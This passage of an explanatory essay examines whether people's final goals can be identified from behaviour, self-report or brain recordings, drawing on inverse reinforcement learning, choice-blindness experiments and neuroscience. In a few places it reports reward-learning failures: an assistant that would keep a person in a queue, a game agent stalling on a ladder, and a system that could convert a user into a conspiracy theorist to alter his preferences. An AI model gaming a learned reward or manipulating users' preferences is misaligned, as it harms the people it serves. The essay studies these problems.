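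We can't work out whether the woman has the meal goal or the mixed goal by observing more of her walk. Researchers call this a problem of identifiability, which is whether the data could in principle rule out every goal but one. Skalse and colleagues note that the ambiguity is harmless if we only want to predict or copy someone's behaviour, since the remaining candidate goals all lead to the same actions. It matters if we want to know whether she values the market for its own sake.

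### Assumptions that rule out the mixed goal

One way to rule out the mixed goal is to assume that rewards depend only on where a person is. The mixed goal violates this assumption, because being at the market is worth 0.45 to a woman who has just come from home and −0.05 to one who has waited there. Under this assumption, behaviour reveals the reward function, up to a constant added to every reward, if the way actions lead from place to place meets a condition given in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Without the assumption, no amount of behavioural data can rule out shaping. But the assumption is doubtful for people, because their enjoyment often depends on what came before, as when a warm kitchen is more pleasant after a walk in the snow.

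Observing someone at two levels of patience could also help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that this can identify a reward function when people choose better options more often but not always, in a specified way. The market shows why. Suppose that there is no meal anywhere, and the woman with the mixed goal considers going to the market and staying there. With a discount of 0.9, this is worth

0.45 − 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 0.45 − 0.45 = 0,

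so she has no reason to go. If she became impatient and discounted by 0.5, but the payments stayed the same, the trip would be worth

0.45 − 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.25 + ...) = 0.40,

and she would set off. A woman who wanted only the meal still wouldn't. In a real experiment, though, researchers would have to make people less patient without changing what they want, and it is hard to see how they could check that they had succeeded.

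Cao and colleagues found that sufficiently different environments can also help, which seems to conflict with the result that shaping works in any environment. The difference is in what earns the reward. If the woman got 0.45 for taking the left-hand road rather than for arriving at the market, rerouting the road would leave her with a reward that was no longer offset by a matching deduction.

### Moving the meal

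Now suppose she wants only to reach the market, and gets 1 point when she first arrives. She still leaves home at once, so her first step looks the same as before. The rest of the walk may not reveal her goal either, because once she has reached the market, she has no reason to stay or to go on, and might wander over to the meal.

We can test this by moving the meal to a café one step from home in the other direction. If she wants only to reach the market, she'll go there as before. If she wants the meal, she'll go to the café. A woman with the mixed goal will also go to the café, because she gets 1 point there straight away and would lose again anything she gained at the market. Moving the meal therefore distinguishes the market goal from the other two, but no rearrangement of places distinguishes the meal goal from the mixed one.

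The same is true of larger goals. A man who wants above all to stay alive and a man who lives for his daughter both look before they cross the road. A fire in the daughter's bedroom may distinguish them. But it could not distinguish the devoted father from one who also enjoys arriving at his daughter's side and feels an equal loss when he leaves, because the pleasure and the loss cancel out.

This kind of test works only if people know what has changed. A hungry woman who hasn't heard about the café will still walk to the market. If we are wrong about what a person believes, we can easily misjudge their goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore assumes that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's picture of the world, and examines which actions remain possible when conditions change.

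### Means that look like ends

An observer can also mistake a means for a final goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. To please her, an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case but look for healthier ice cream in the second.

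A common method of learning rewards from human choices can't distinguish these cases. It assumes that people choose whatever gives them more reward during the period they are comparing. Marklund and colleagues showed that if people also consider what comes afterwards, and choose between single steps, the method learns how *useful* each situation is instead of how much they want it for its own sake. For example, if a woman who wants only the meal chooses the market over home because it is closer to the food, the method would wrongly infer that she likes being at the market for its own sake.

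Even a small error of this kind can have large effects. Suppose someone spends an average of 100 days at home, then one unpleasant day in a queue and one day at a concert she loves. Each day at home is worth 0, the queue −1 and the concert 20, so she averages 19/102, or about 0.19 a day. An assistant sees how readily she joins the queue and concludes that queueing is worth 1. By its figures, going to concerts averages 21/102, or about 0.21 a day, while queueing for ever averages 1. If it could, it would keep her in the queue permanently, where she would actually average −1 a day. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this for three such states. They also describe a program that learned to play the game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward function based on human judgements. It had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung.

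An observer making the same error would take survival for a super-goal, because staying alive is a means to almost everything else. They would also put money and perhaps status near the top of everyone's list. Sometimes they will be right, as with the driver who grew fond of the road to the shops. To find out whether someone wants a thing for its own sake, we have to remove whatever made it useful and see whether they still want it.

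### Taking away the point

Psychologists do this with animals in outcome devaluation experiments. Typically, they train a rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they make the food less desirable, either by making the rat ill after it eats some or by letting it eat until it is full. When they give the lever back, pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn afresh from the food that pressing has bad results. If it presses less, it must be combining what it already knew about the lever with its new attitude to the food. The experiment on salt-starved rats applied the same logic in reverse, by making a disgusting taste desirable.

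If a rat presses a lever less once it no longer wants the food, it was pressing to get the food. A rat that keeps pressing at the old rate may still not value pressing for its own sake, because after long training rats often go on pressing out of what psychologists usually call habit. The student in the earlier example might likewise keep working late after learning that employers never look at grades. If she also switched to whatever new way of studying earned better marks, she would seem to want the grade itself, but if she only kept sitting at the same desk until midnight, it would look more like habit.

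*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turned this reasoning into a formal test. It defines agents roughly as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if someone widened the pipe. A thermostat wouldn't adapt either if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known. People usually count as agents, and they are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them what has changed.

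Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ice makes it slide the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Going right therefore gets it the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

while going left gets it the cheese with probability 0.30. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that has learned about the change should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that it usually slides the wrong way.

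To find out whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, the experimenters break the link between position and cheese, for instance by giving the mouse cheese half the time wherever it stands. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position was only a means to the cheese. In general, Kenton and colleagues treat something as valued for itself if the agent still adapts to changes in it after the experimenters have cut off everything it leads to. Batson used a similar idea when he let students escape the sight of Elaine's suffering without helping her.

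The result depends on which variables the model includes. If the mouse wants cheese only for the pleasure of eating it, and the model has no variable for pleasure, cheese will look like the final goal. To test the view that everyone ultimately wants pleasure, we would have to separate success from the pleasure it brings, which is much harder than moving cheese. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that two versions of essentially the same model can lead to different conclusions about whether the mouse is an agent at all. It proposes treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead, measured by how accurately a goal predicts behaviour. This suits people better, since they do some things on purpose and others out of habit.

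### When people may be choosing badly

The proof behind the mouse test assumes that agents always choose their best option. People don't, and a mistaken choice can look just like a strange desire. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we can infer when we know neither what a person wants nor how well they pursue it, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns wants into actions, including its biases and mistakes.

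They found that any behaviour fits any reward function, if we choose the planner to match. The proof is very short. Take a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour we observed. For the woman who walks to her meal, the possible explanations include these:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To reach the meal | She picks the best option. |
| To avoid the meal | She picks the worst option. |
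| Nothing | She takes this walk whatever she wants. |
| To do whatever she does at each moment | She picks the most rewarding next action. |

Moving the meal to the café doesn't help identify her goal, because a woman who hates meals and always makes the worst choice by her own standards would go straight there too. The other explanations can also fit everything she would do in every possible town.

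When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the woman's goal and her way of choosing adds little more than two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether she loves meals or hates them. The explanations in the last two rows may even be simpler than the true one. Every explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, but the true one also has to specify which parts of it are mistakes. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the true explanation has to include the size of each error.

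This last step is a conjecture supported by examples, not a theorem. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short. But in any reasonable language the minus signs add very little length, so the reversed-goal problem remains.

The result gives a defender of fixed super-goals another way to explain away counterexamples. A hunger striker might want above all to survive, and a priest might want descendants, but both might pursue these goals very badly. Their behaviour alone could not rule this out.

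Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that we can never know what people want. People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. If a man puts salt in his coffee and spits it out, nobody thinks he wanted salty coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call "normative assumptions". One might be that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which would rule out the interpretation that the woman hates meals. Another might be that mistakes become rarer when people have time, information and a chance to change their minds, which would give us good reason to doubt that the hunger strikers starved by mistake.

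These assumptions rule out some goals, but they don't distinguish the meal goal from the mixed goal, because a person pursuing either one would be choosing competently. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In research that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

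Wrong assumptions about how people make mistakes can also mislead researchers badly. Many methods assume that errors are random and that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Someone who wants to lose weight but eats biscuits every evening doesn't fit this pattern, and researchers using such a method may conclude that she prefers biscuits to being slim. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that such inferences can be very fragile when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, and that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to recover what people want. Evidence about how the brain makes choices might help researchers check these models.

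### Assuming that goals stay fixed

Most of these methods also assume that a person's final goal never changes, which is the point in dispute. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note that standard techniques for matching AI systems to human preferences represent those preferences with a single, fixed reward function. If researchers fitted such a function to forty years of somebody's choices, they would find one unchanging goal, because the method can't produce any other result.

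Carroll and colleagues instead let the reward function vary with the person's state of mind. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would hate this and rates it −100. After the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further showing 100.

A defender of fixed goals can count Bob's state of mind as part of his circumstances and say that he has one permanent goal, which is to enjoy whatever he sees at the time. This is close to "money until forty, then God", but here the description leads to a prediction. Three showings would bring Bob −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so if he has this goal and is far-sighted, he should ask the system to convert him. If he understands the offer and refuses, the defender has to drop the claim that Bob has this goal, or say that he planned badly because he is short-sighted.

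## What people can report about their own goals

Self-report may settle some questions that behaviour leaves open. Nobody watching the woman walk to the market could tell whether she enjoys arriving there, but she could tell them if they asked. One argument for fixed super-goals relies only on self-report, and anyone can try it on themselves.

### Trying to want misery

Most people find that they can't want their own misery for its own sake, rather than as a penance or a way to grow stronger, however hard they try. Their other goals may have changed, as when they took up the cello or lost interest in football. A believer in fixed super-goals may say that avoiding misery is such a goal.

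People may be unable to want misery because of what the word means. If "misery" means a state that a person badly wants to escape, then by definition nobody can want it on balance. But we can describe pain, exhaustion or grief without saying whether the person wants it, and some people do seem to want these states. A widow might refuse a pill that would end her grief overnight, because she thinks her husband's death deserves grief. Someone who believes that avoiding misery is a built-in goal can reply that she would feel even worse if she took the pill. That may be true, but it is a claim about this widow, and our own failure to want misery doesn't support it.

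People also can't usually want things at will. Someone who tried to start wanting, by this evening and for its own sake, to own as many bottle tops as possible would probably fail, but hardly anyone would call their indifference to bottle tops an innate top-level goal. It is also hard to stop caring about a sister by choice. No baby is born knowing who its sister is, so a learned attachment can be as hard to change by effort of will as an innate one. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote about things people can't help caring about.

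People can't change their beliefs at will either. If someone offered you a thousand pounds to believe that Paris is in Spain, you couldn't do it, because the money isn't evidence about Paris. A better map could change your mind. Likewise, someone trying to want misery as an exercise has no reason to think that misery is worth wanting. All four positions predict that the attempt will fail, even Deutsch's, since he expects people to change their goals in response to good arguments, not on command.

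Even if the failure did reveal an inborn and permanent aversion to misery, it wouldn't show that this aversion outranks every other goal. The Irish hunger strikers refused food even though they presumably couldn't make themselves enjoy starving.

### Stockings and bystanders

The argument also assumes that people can tell what they want and why. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the best-known evidence against this. In a supposed consumer survey, 52 people judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Another 378 people, who compared four different nightgowns, also tended to favour the right. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had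 mattered.

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Afterwards they asked participants, in every way they could think of, whether the other people had influenced them. These participants, too, consistently said no.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as they explain a stranger's, by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice. In one experiment, participants read a portfolio about a woman and judged her on four qualities. The researchers varied which of five facts participants learned about her, such as whether she was attractive, to measure each fact's actual effect. Participants then reported how much each fact had influenced them, while outsiders who had not seen the portfolio guessed how such facts would affect their own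 judgement.

| Judgement | Correlation of participants' reports with outsiders' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants and outsiders were both right about intelligence, presumably because everyone knows what is supposed to count as a sign of it. For the other qualities, both groups shared a mistaken theory. Critics have disputed the statistics, and one reanalysis concluded that participants did have access to their own thinking.

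If Nisbett and Wilson are right, we should be careful about how we interpret the student's answers when her friend keeps asking what each thing is for. If everyone's answers ended at happiness, that would fit the fixed super-goals view, but it would also fit the hypothesis that people have all learned to regard happiness as an acceptable place to stop. Nisbett and Wilson propose crediting people with awareness only if their reports are more accurate than the guesses of outsiders who know the general situation. If a stranger could predict the student's answers, they may reflect her culture more than her own goals.

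The researchers admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They add that their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

There is also some doubt about what the shoppers got wrong. A commentary published with *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) suggests that they may have gone from left to right, switching to the next pair whenever it was as good as the last. Position would then have affected their choice without being their reason for it, so they would have been right to deny that they liked a pair for being on the right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that the stocking case is about what *caused* the shoppers' decision-making, while introspection is supposed to reveal the decision-making itself.

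### Reasons for a choice nobody made

People sometimes explain their choices with reasons that cannot be true. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

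Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Including people who later claimed to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. People noticed about as often whether or not the two faces were alike. They defended the face they had rejected with as much confidence, detail and feeling as their real choices. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had, as if someone who had picked a blonde woman said they liked the woman's dark hair. Others described the face they had originally chosen, so some memory of the real choice survived.

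The researchers called this choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that some participants noticed but were too polite to say so. In a second experiment with 80 people, the detection rate was similar, at 27.5 per cent. The effect also occurs with food and drink. Hall (2010) reports that shoppers detected no more than a third of swaps between jams or teas they had just sampled, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

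A slight preference for one stranger's face is very different from a final goal. The Lund group later used similar tricks to reverse people's answers to questions about moral principles and political policies, and many participants then argued for the opposite of what they had just said. Moral and political views are closer to the values in dispute, but people answering a survey may never have thought much about the question. We can't assume that a priest would be as easily persuaded that he had never wanted to be a priest.

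People who fail to notice a swap don't necessarily adopt a new preference. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 62 per cent of the responses from people who missed the swap still fitted their original preferences, and only 20 per cent implied a significant change.

### Remembering more carefully

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that people could do better with help. They repeated the photograph experiment with 30 students. For two of the three swaps, they asked for reasons in the usual way. For the other, they gave the student the photograph face down and began a long interview. The interviewer asked the student to go back in memory to the moment of choosing, then describe what they had looked at, in what order, and how they knew they had decided. The interviewer never asked "why?", because that question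 invites people to make up explanations.

When the students turned the photograph over after such an interview, they spotted about a third of the swaps immediately, compared with a tenth without the interview. Including the swaps they reported only later, they detected 80 per cent, compared with 33 per cent.

This suggests that choice blindness is partly a failure of attention and memory, which people can overcome. However, the interviews lasted between 17 and 45 minutes, while the ordinary questions took a minute at most, so the extra time spent on one face might have helped regardless of the method. The interviewer also knew which photographs were false. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that this could hardly have mattered, because the interviewer suggested nothing about the faces and the transcripts are available to check.

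Remembering a face is different from knowing why you chose it. A student who recalls looking at a woman's eyes will notice if the eyes are wrong, but she could still be mistaken in thinking the eyes attracted her. To find out, researchers would have to change the eyes in some photographs and see whether her choices changed as she expected.

### Knowing what you want without knowing why

People can be wrong about what caused them to act without being wrong about what they value. The stocking shoppers, for example, may have known which pair they preferred even if they were wrong about why they chose it. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are feeling and attending to, and that nearly everyone thinks people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does.

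This reply applies to only some of the reports that matter here. A student who says "I want the grade" is reporting what she wants. If she says "I want it for the sake of a job", she is also reporting what keeps her wanting it, and implying that she would stop if the grade no longer helped. People could be reliable about the first kind of report but not the second, and so be able to list many of their goals without being able to tell us which is at the top.

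Even reports of what people feel don't always match what they do. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people with a fear of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock, but not when a snake appeared. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sound wasn't their heartbeat, but they reported no less fear of snakes. They may have become less afraid without reporting it, or they may have reported their fear accurately and gone closer anyway.

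### Motives in stories

Some psychologists try to measure motives without asking about them. In a picture story exercise, people write short stories about ambiguous pictures, and trained scorers count the motives that appear. *Implicit Motives and Men's Perceived Constraint in Fatherhood* describes a typical version with six pictures, including a boxer, a ship's captain and a couple by a river. Participants looked at each picture for ten seconds and wrote for four minutes. Scorers counted a character's sadness about a separation as a sign of affiliation, the desire for close relationships, and a character's wish to influence others as a sign of power.

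The motives people express in their writing barely correlate with the motives they report on questionnaires, although the two should match if people know their own motives. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combined 56 samples with 6,151 people and found an overall correlation of 0.13, so differences on one measure accounted for less than 2 per cent of the differences on the other (0.13² ≈ 0.017). The correlation was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and only 0.04 for power.

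The problem may be that scores from the stories are unreliable. *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT* (Gruber and Kreuzpointner, 2013) cites a review which found that internal consistency, a measure of how well scores from different pictures agree, rarely exceeded 0.3 to 0.4. Another researcher estimated that the correlation between scores from two sittings falls from 0.71 after a day to 0.25 after ten years.

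Defenders reply that the usual statistic is unsuitable because it assumes that each picture should bring out the same motive to the same degree, but someone who has just written about ambition may want to write about something else. Gruber and Kreuzpointner propose measuring agreement between types of content instead of between pictures, and find that this gives higher figures.

Poor reliability can't easily explain such a weak correlation. Suppose that the stories had a reliability of only 0.3, the questionnaires had one of 0.8, and both measured exactly the same motive. We would then expect a correlation of about

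√(0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.49.

The reliability of the stories would have to be only about 0.02 to bring this down to 0.13. If the stories are more reliable than they look, as their defenders claim, the gap is even harder to explain by low reliability.

Or both measures may work but measure different things. The stories are meant to capture implicit motives, which operate outside awareness. According to *The added value of implicit motives for management research*, these generally predict spontaneous behaviour and effort, while self-reported motives predict deliberate choices and judgements. In one experiment, researchers measured the implicit desire to achieve with a reaction-time task instead of stories. This measure predicted how hard people tried to improve at a task, but their self-reports did not. A man might compete hard in any contest without thinking of himself as ambitious, and sincerely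 choose a quiet career. His questionnaire answers would describe a different motive from the one in his stories, so they wouldn't be a mistake. If people have two largely independent sets of motives, it is also harder to believe that one goal governs both, though a defender of that idea could say that both serve a deeper goal.

### What people's answers can add

Even the researchers who discovered choice blindness call self-report indispensable to the human sciences (Lund University, *Choice Blindness summary*, 2011). Self-report can reveal conflict that behaviour doesn't show. If two men refuse food, and one says he is desperately hungry while the other says he has no appetite, only the first is overriding a desire.

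People can also say whether they endorse a desire. Two smokers may want a cigarette equally, but one is content to want it while the other would gladly be rid of the craving. We can learn about this difference by asking them, and it may help predict which of them will try to quit.

People's reports of whether their goals have changed can be unreliable. In an experiment by the psychologists Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who felt they had chosen freely moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and believed they had held it all along. Someone who says "I have always wanted this" may therefore have forgotten wanting something else, which would make goals seem more fixed than they are. Asking people several times over the years, or reading their old letters and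 diaries, is safer than relying on their memory.

We can also check what people say against what they do. If the lawyer in the village says that she no longer cares about her standing, we would expect her not to be upset when her old firm leaves her name out of its history, and to turn down a prestigious job that would spoil her new life. If she passes several tests like these that she couldn't have prepared for, her report becomes much more credible, though this doesn't prove that no hidden goal remains.

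### When the theory predicts the denial

Defenders of built-in super-goals sometimes say that people can't see their own. Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) gives a good reason to take this seriously, pointing out that we can remember a birthday party but not the brain activity that stored the memory. In Dai's model, too, the part of the mind that speaks doesn't know what the status-seeking part wants. Such a theory predicts that a volunteer at a food bank will sincerely deny being there for status, so her denial can't refute it.

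Her denial supports the theory only if it would be less likely under a rival theory. Suppose we start with even odds between the theory that status is everyone's hidden super-goal and a rival theory that it is one motive among several. If the chance that she denies it is 99 per cent under the hidden-goal theory and 90 per cent under the rival, her denial raises the probability of the hidden-goal theory from 50 to about 52 per cent (99/189). But if she admits that she came for status, the probability falls to about 9 per cent (1/11), because the theory implies that she would almost certainly not see it. A defender who takes denials as a sign of concealment therefore can't also count admissions as evidence for the theory.

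A theory of human goals that fits whatever people say about themselves may still be true, but nobody can test it by asking people, so its defenders need other evidence. People are also tempted to explain their own behaviour in ways that fit any outcome. Nisbett and Wilson describe an insomniac who blames stress for his sleeplessness. When he sleeps well on the most stressful night of his life, he decides that the stress must have exhausted him.

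Researchers can sometimes show that a sincere denial is wrong. Latané and Darley's participants denied that the other bystanders had influenced them, but the researchers had varied the number of bystanders and found that it affected how participants responded. The denials were not evidence of that influence. Someone who believes in a hidden desire for status needs a similar experiment, in which changing the status at stake changes what people do even when they sincerely say it won't.

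Köllner and Schultheiss came closer to a real test of denial, because their prediction could have failed. They predicted that questionnaire and story scores would be slightly correlated for achievement and affiliation but not for power, because people are reluctant to admit that they want power. The results matched the prediction for all three motives. But the correlation for power is fairly uncertain, with a plausible range from about −0.06 to 0.13, which overlaps with the ranges for achievement and affiliation. The true correlations could therefore be the same for all three, in which case people would be no more inclined to deny wanting power than wanting friends.

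## Why a goal cannot simply be read off the brain

If people can't reliably say what they ultimately want, researchers might learn more by examining their brains. With a machine that recorded everything in the student's brain, they could look for her top goal, then check whether any other part of the brain, such as the circuits she reasons with, could change it. They wouldn't have to rely on her honesty or memory, or wait for her to face a fire.

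The record would have to include every physical detail that her goals depend on, and the researchers would have to recognise a goal in it. They would also have to tell a top-level goal from one that is only strong, and a goal that can't change from one that hasn't changed yet.

### What researchers have mapped

Anatomists map a brain's wiring by cutting the brain into extremely thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope and tracing each nerve fibre from one slice to the next. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which through contacts called synapses.

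| Tissue | Cells | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans*, whole nervous system (1986) | 302 neurons | About 7,000, including those onto muscles |
| Fruit fly, whole brain of an adult female (2024) | About 139,000 neurons | About 50 million |
| Mouse, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex (2025) | About 200,000 cells of all kinds | About 520 million |
| Human, a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex (2024) | About 57,000 cells of all kinds | About 150 million |
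| Human, whole brain (not mapped) | About 86 billion neurons | 100 trillion or more |

In 2025 another team released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, covering about 166,000 neurons. Nobody has yet mapped the whole brain of a mouse, let alone a person.

The human sample came from a patient during epilepsy surgery, and its images fill about 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole human brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so mapping one in the same detail would take about 1.7 trillion gigabytes. The process would also destroy the brain, so nobody could map the same person at twenty and again at sixty.

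Scanners can record brain activity in living people, but much less precisely. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow, which lag a few seconds behind neural activity. Researchers often divide the brain into cubes about 3 millimetres across, and each cube of cortex contains several hundred thousand neurons. If half of them became more active and the other half less, the scanner might show no change.

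The roundworm shows that even a complete wiring diagram can leave out much of what matters. In 2023 Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton reported using light to activate the neurons of living worms one at a time while recording how other neurons in the head responded. Across more than 23,000 pairs of neurons, the responses often differed from what the researchers expected based on the wiring diagram.

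One reason is that a wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or quiets the next neuron. Another is that neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which can drift to cells those neurons have no synapse with. Some of the signals disappeared in mutant worms that release fewer of these chemicals. Hunger also alters their release, so two worms with identical wiring could respond differently to the same food. A record of the student's goals would therefore need to include her brain's chemistry as well as its connections.

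### A thermostat and a robot

Suppose researchers solve all these problems and record every molecule. A commenter on Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* pointed out that a physical description of the world still contains particles and forces but nothing called a want. In his view, anyone who says a physical system has a preference is interpreting it, much as a reader interprets marks on paper as words.

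Another commenter replied that some cases are not a matter of opinion. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with its setting and switches the heating to reduce the gap. To decide whether another system has a preference, he suggested comparing what would happen to its surroundings with and without it. On a cold day, a room with a thermostat set to 20 degrees ends up at about 20 degrees, whether it starts at 10 or 15. Without the thermostat, it gets as cold as the street. By this test, a system prefers a state if we can accurately describe the difference it makes as movement towards that state.

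Other readers objected that somebody has to decide where the system ends. If a householder turns up the dial whenever she comes home, the thermostat may prefer 20 degrees while the thermostat and householder together prefer 23. Somebody also has to choose a theory of what would have happened without the system. Someone who thinks the thermostat has a goal could answer that some boundaries are plainly better than others, just as Newton's mechanics is better than Aristotle's. But reasonable tests give different results even for the thermostat, which fails the test for agents that Kenton and colleagues proposed.

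A brain is much harder to interpret than a thermostat, partly because people have beliefs and make mistakes. Dai suggested that the problem is solvable in principle. Engineers can turn a goal into a machine that pursues it, so we could imagine listing every possible machine for every possible goal, including badly built ones, and looking for one that matches the brain. But a good machine for one goal could be identical to a faulty machine for another. Dai described this difficulty by saying that one agent's bias is another agent's heuristic, and Armstrong and Mindermann later raised the same problem.

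Inspecting the brain would still help. If the brain record showed that the woman walking to her meal compared several routes and would have taken another had the first been blocked, we could reject the idea that she takes this walk regardless of what she wants. But we couldn't tell from the record which of her habits are errors.

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a machine whose workings we know completely. The robot moves forward, scans with a camera, and fires a laser wherever the image contains more than a set amount of blue. Anyone watching would conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue things. But if a grey projector casts a blue hologram into the room, the robot keeps shooting harmlessly at the hologram and ignores the projector. If someone fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot doesn't resist the lens or correct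 for it, and starts shooting yellow things instead.

Alexander argues that the robot has no goal of minimising blue. Its designers may have had a goal, such as killing terrorists in blue uniforms, but they gave the robot only a rule about camera images. A more complicated goal, such as minimising whatever looks blue through the current lens except for holograms, would only restate the rule. He then imagines giving the robot a separate, intelligent module that learns about the robot only by watching its behaviour. The module might decide that it was on a holy quest against blue and feel ashamed when the robot began to shoot at yellow.

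According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the migration and the plant growth are drifting out of step, but the caribou still follow day length. A complete record of a caribou's brain might reveal a circuit that responds to longer days, but nothing in that circuit need represent reaching fresh plants. Reaching fresh plants explains why the circuit evolved, just as survival and reproduction may explain why circuits in a human brain evolved.

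In the comments on Alexander's essay, Dai asked about a robot that does have an explicit goal. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured squares, predicts what its laser will do, and prefers grids with fewer blue squares. We could find this preference in its program, but we still wouldn't know what the preference means in a world that isn't made of coloured squares. Another reader noted that changing the camera might satisfy it just as well as destroying blue objects would. If the student's brain contained a goal defined in terms of concepts she formed as a child, we would also have to ask what that goal meant once she learned that some of those concepts were mistaken.

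Unlike the first robot, a person who hated blue and understood projectors would smash the projector. People can also reflect on what they want, and one commenter argued that this ability, which the robot lacks, makes it meaningful to ask what a person really wants. Still, the example shows that a complete description of a machine needn't include a goal, even when the machine's behaviour strongly suggests one. We know the robot would ignore the projector because we can work out what its program would do in a new situation. A complete record of a brain would similarly let researchers simulate the brain and test it in thousands of invented situations. But they would still have to infer its goals from what it did, and different goals can lead to the same choices in every situation.

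### Neuroscience on a computer chip

Neuroscientists can't easily use brains to test how well their methods recover what a system is doing, because nobody knows the right answer to compare the results with. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Atari games console.

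Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Unlike the worm's wiring diagram, this one was enough to simulate the chip perfectly, because engineers know exactly how a transistor's output depends on its inputs. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three kinds of behaviour.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
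|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games. | Those transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and none belongs to a particular game. |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the screen | A few responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel. | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting the brightness. |
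| Average the activity in each region | Different regions had different rhythms, much as in a brain. | The rhythms are a by-product of the computation. |
| Use activity in one region to predict activity in another | The analysis found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, but in *Pitfall* it missed the reverse effect. | Each affects the other. |
| Look for patterns across all the transistors | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information. |

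These methods found real structure, but none of them produced the description of the chip that an electrical engineering student would learn in a first course, even though the researchers could measure every transistor at every moment. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next, using modules made of simpler circuits, which are made of transistors.

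*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, describes a similar failure. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that were hit with a hammer in different places and finds that the few that can't display video properly all have damaged video cards. She has learned that the card is necessary for video, but not how it produces a picture.

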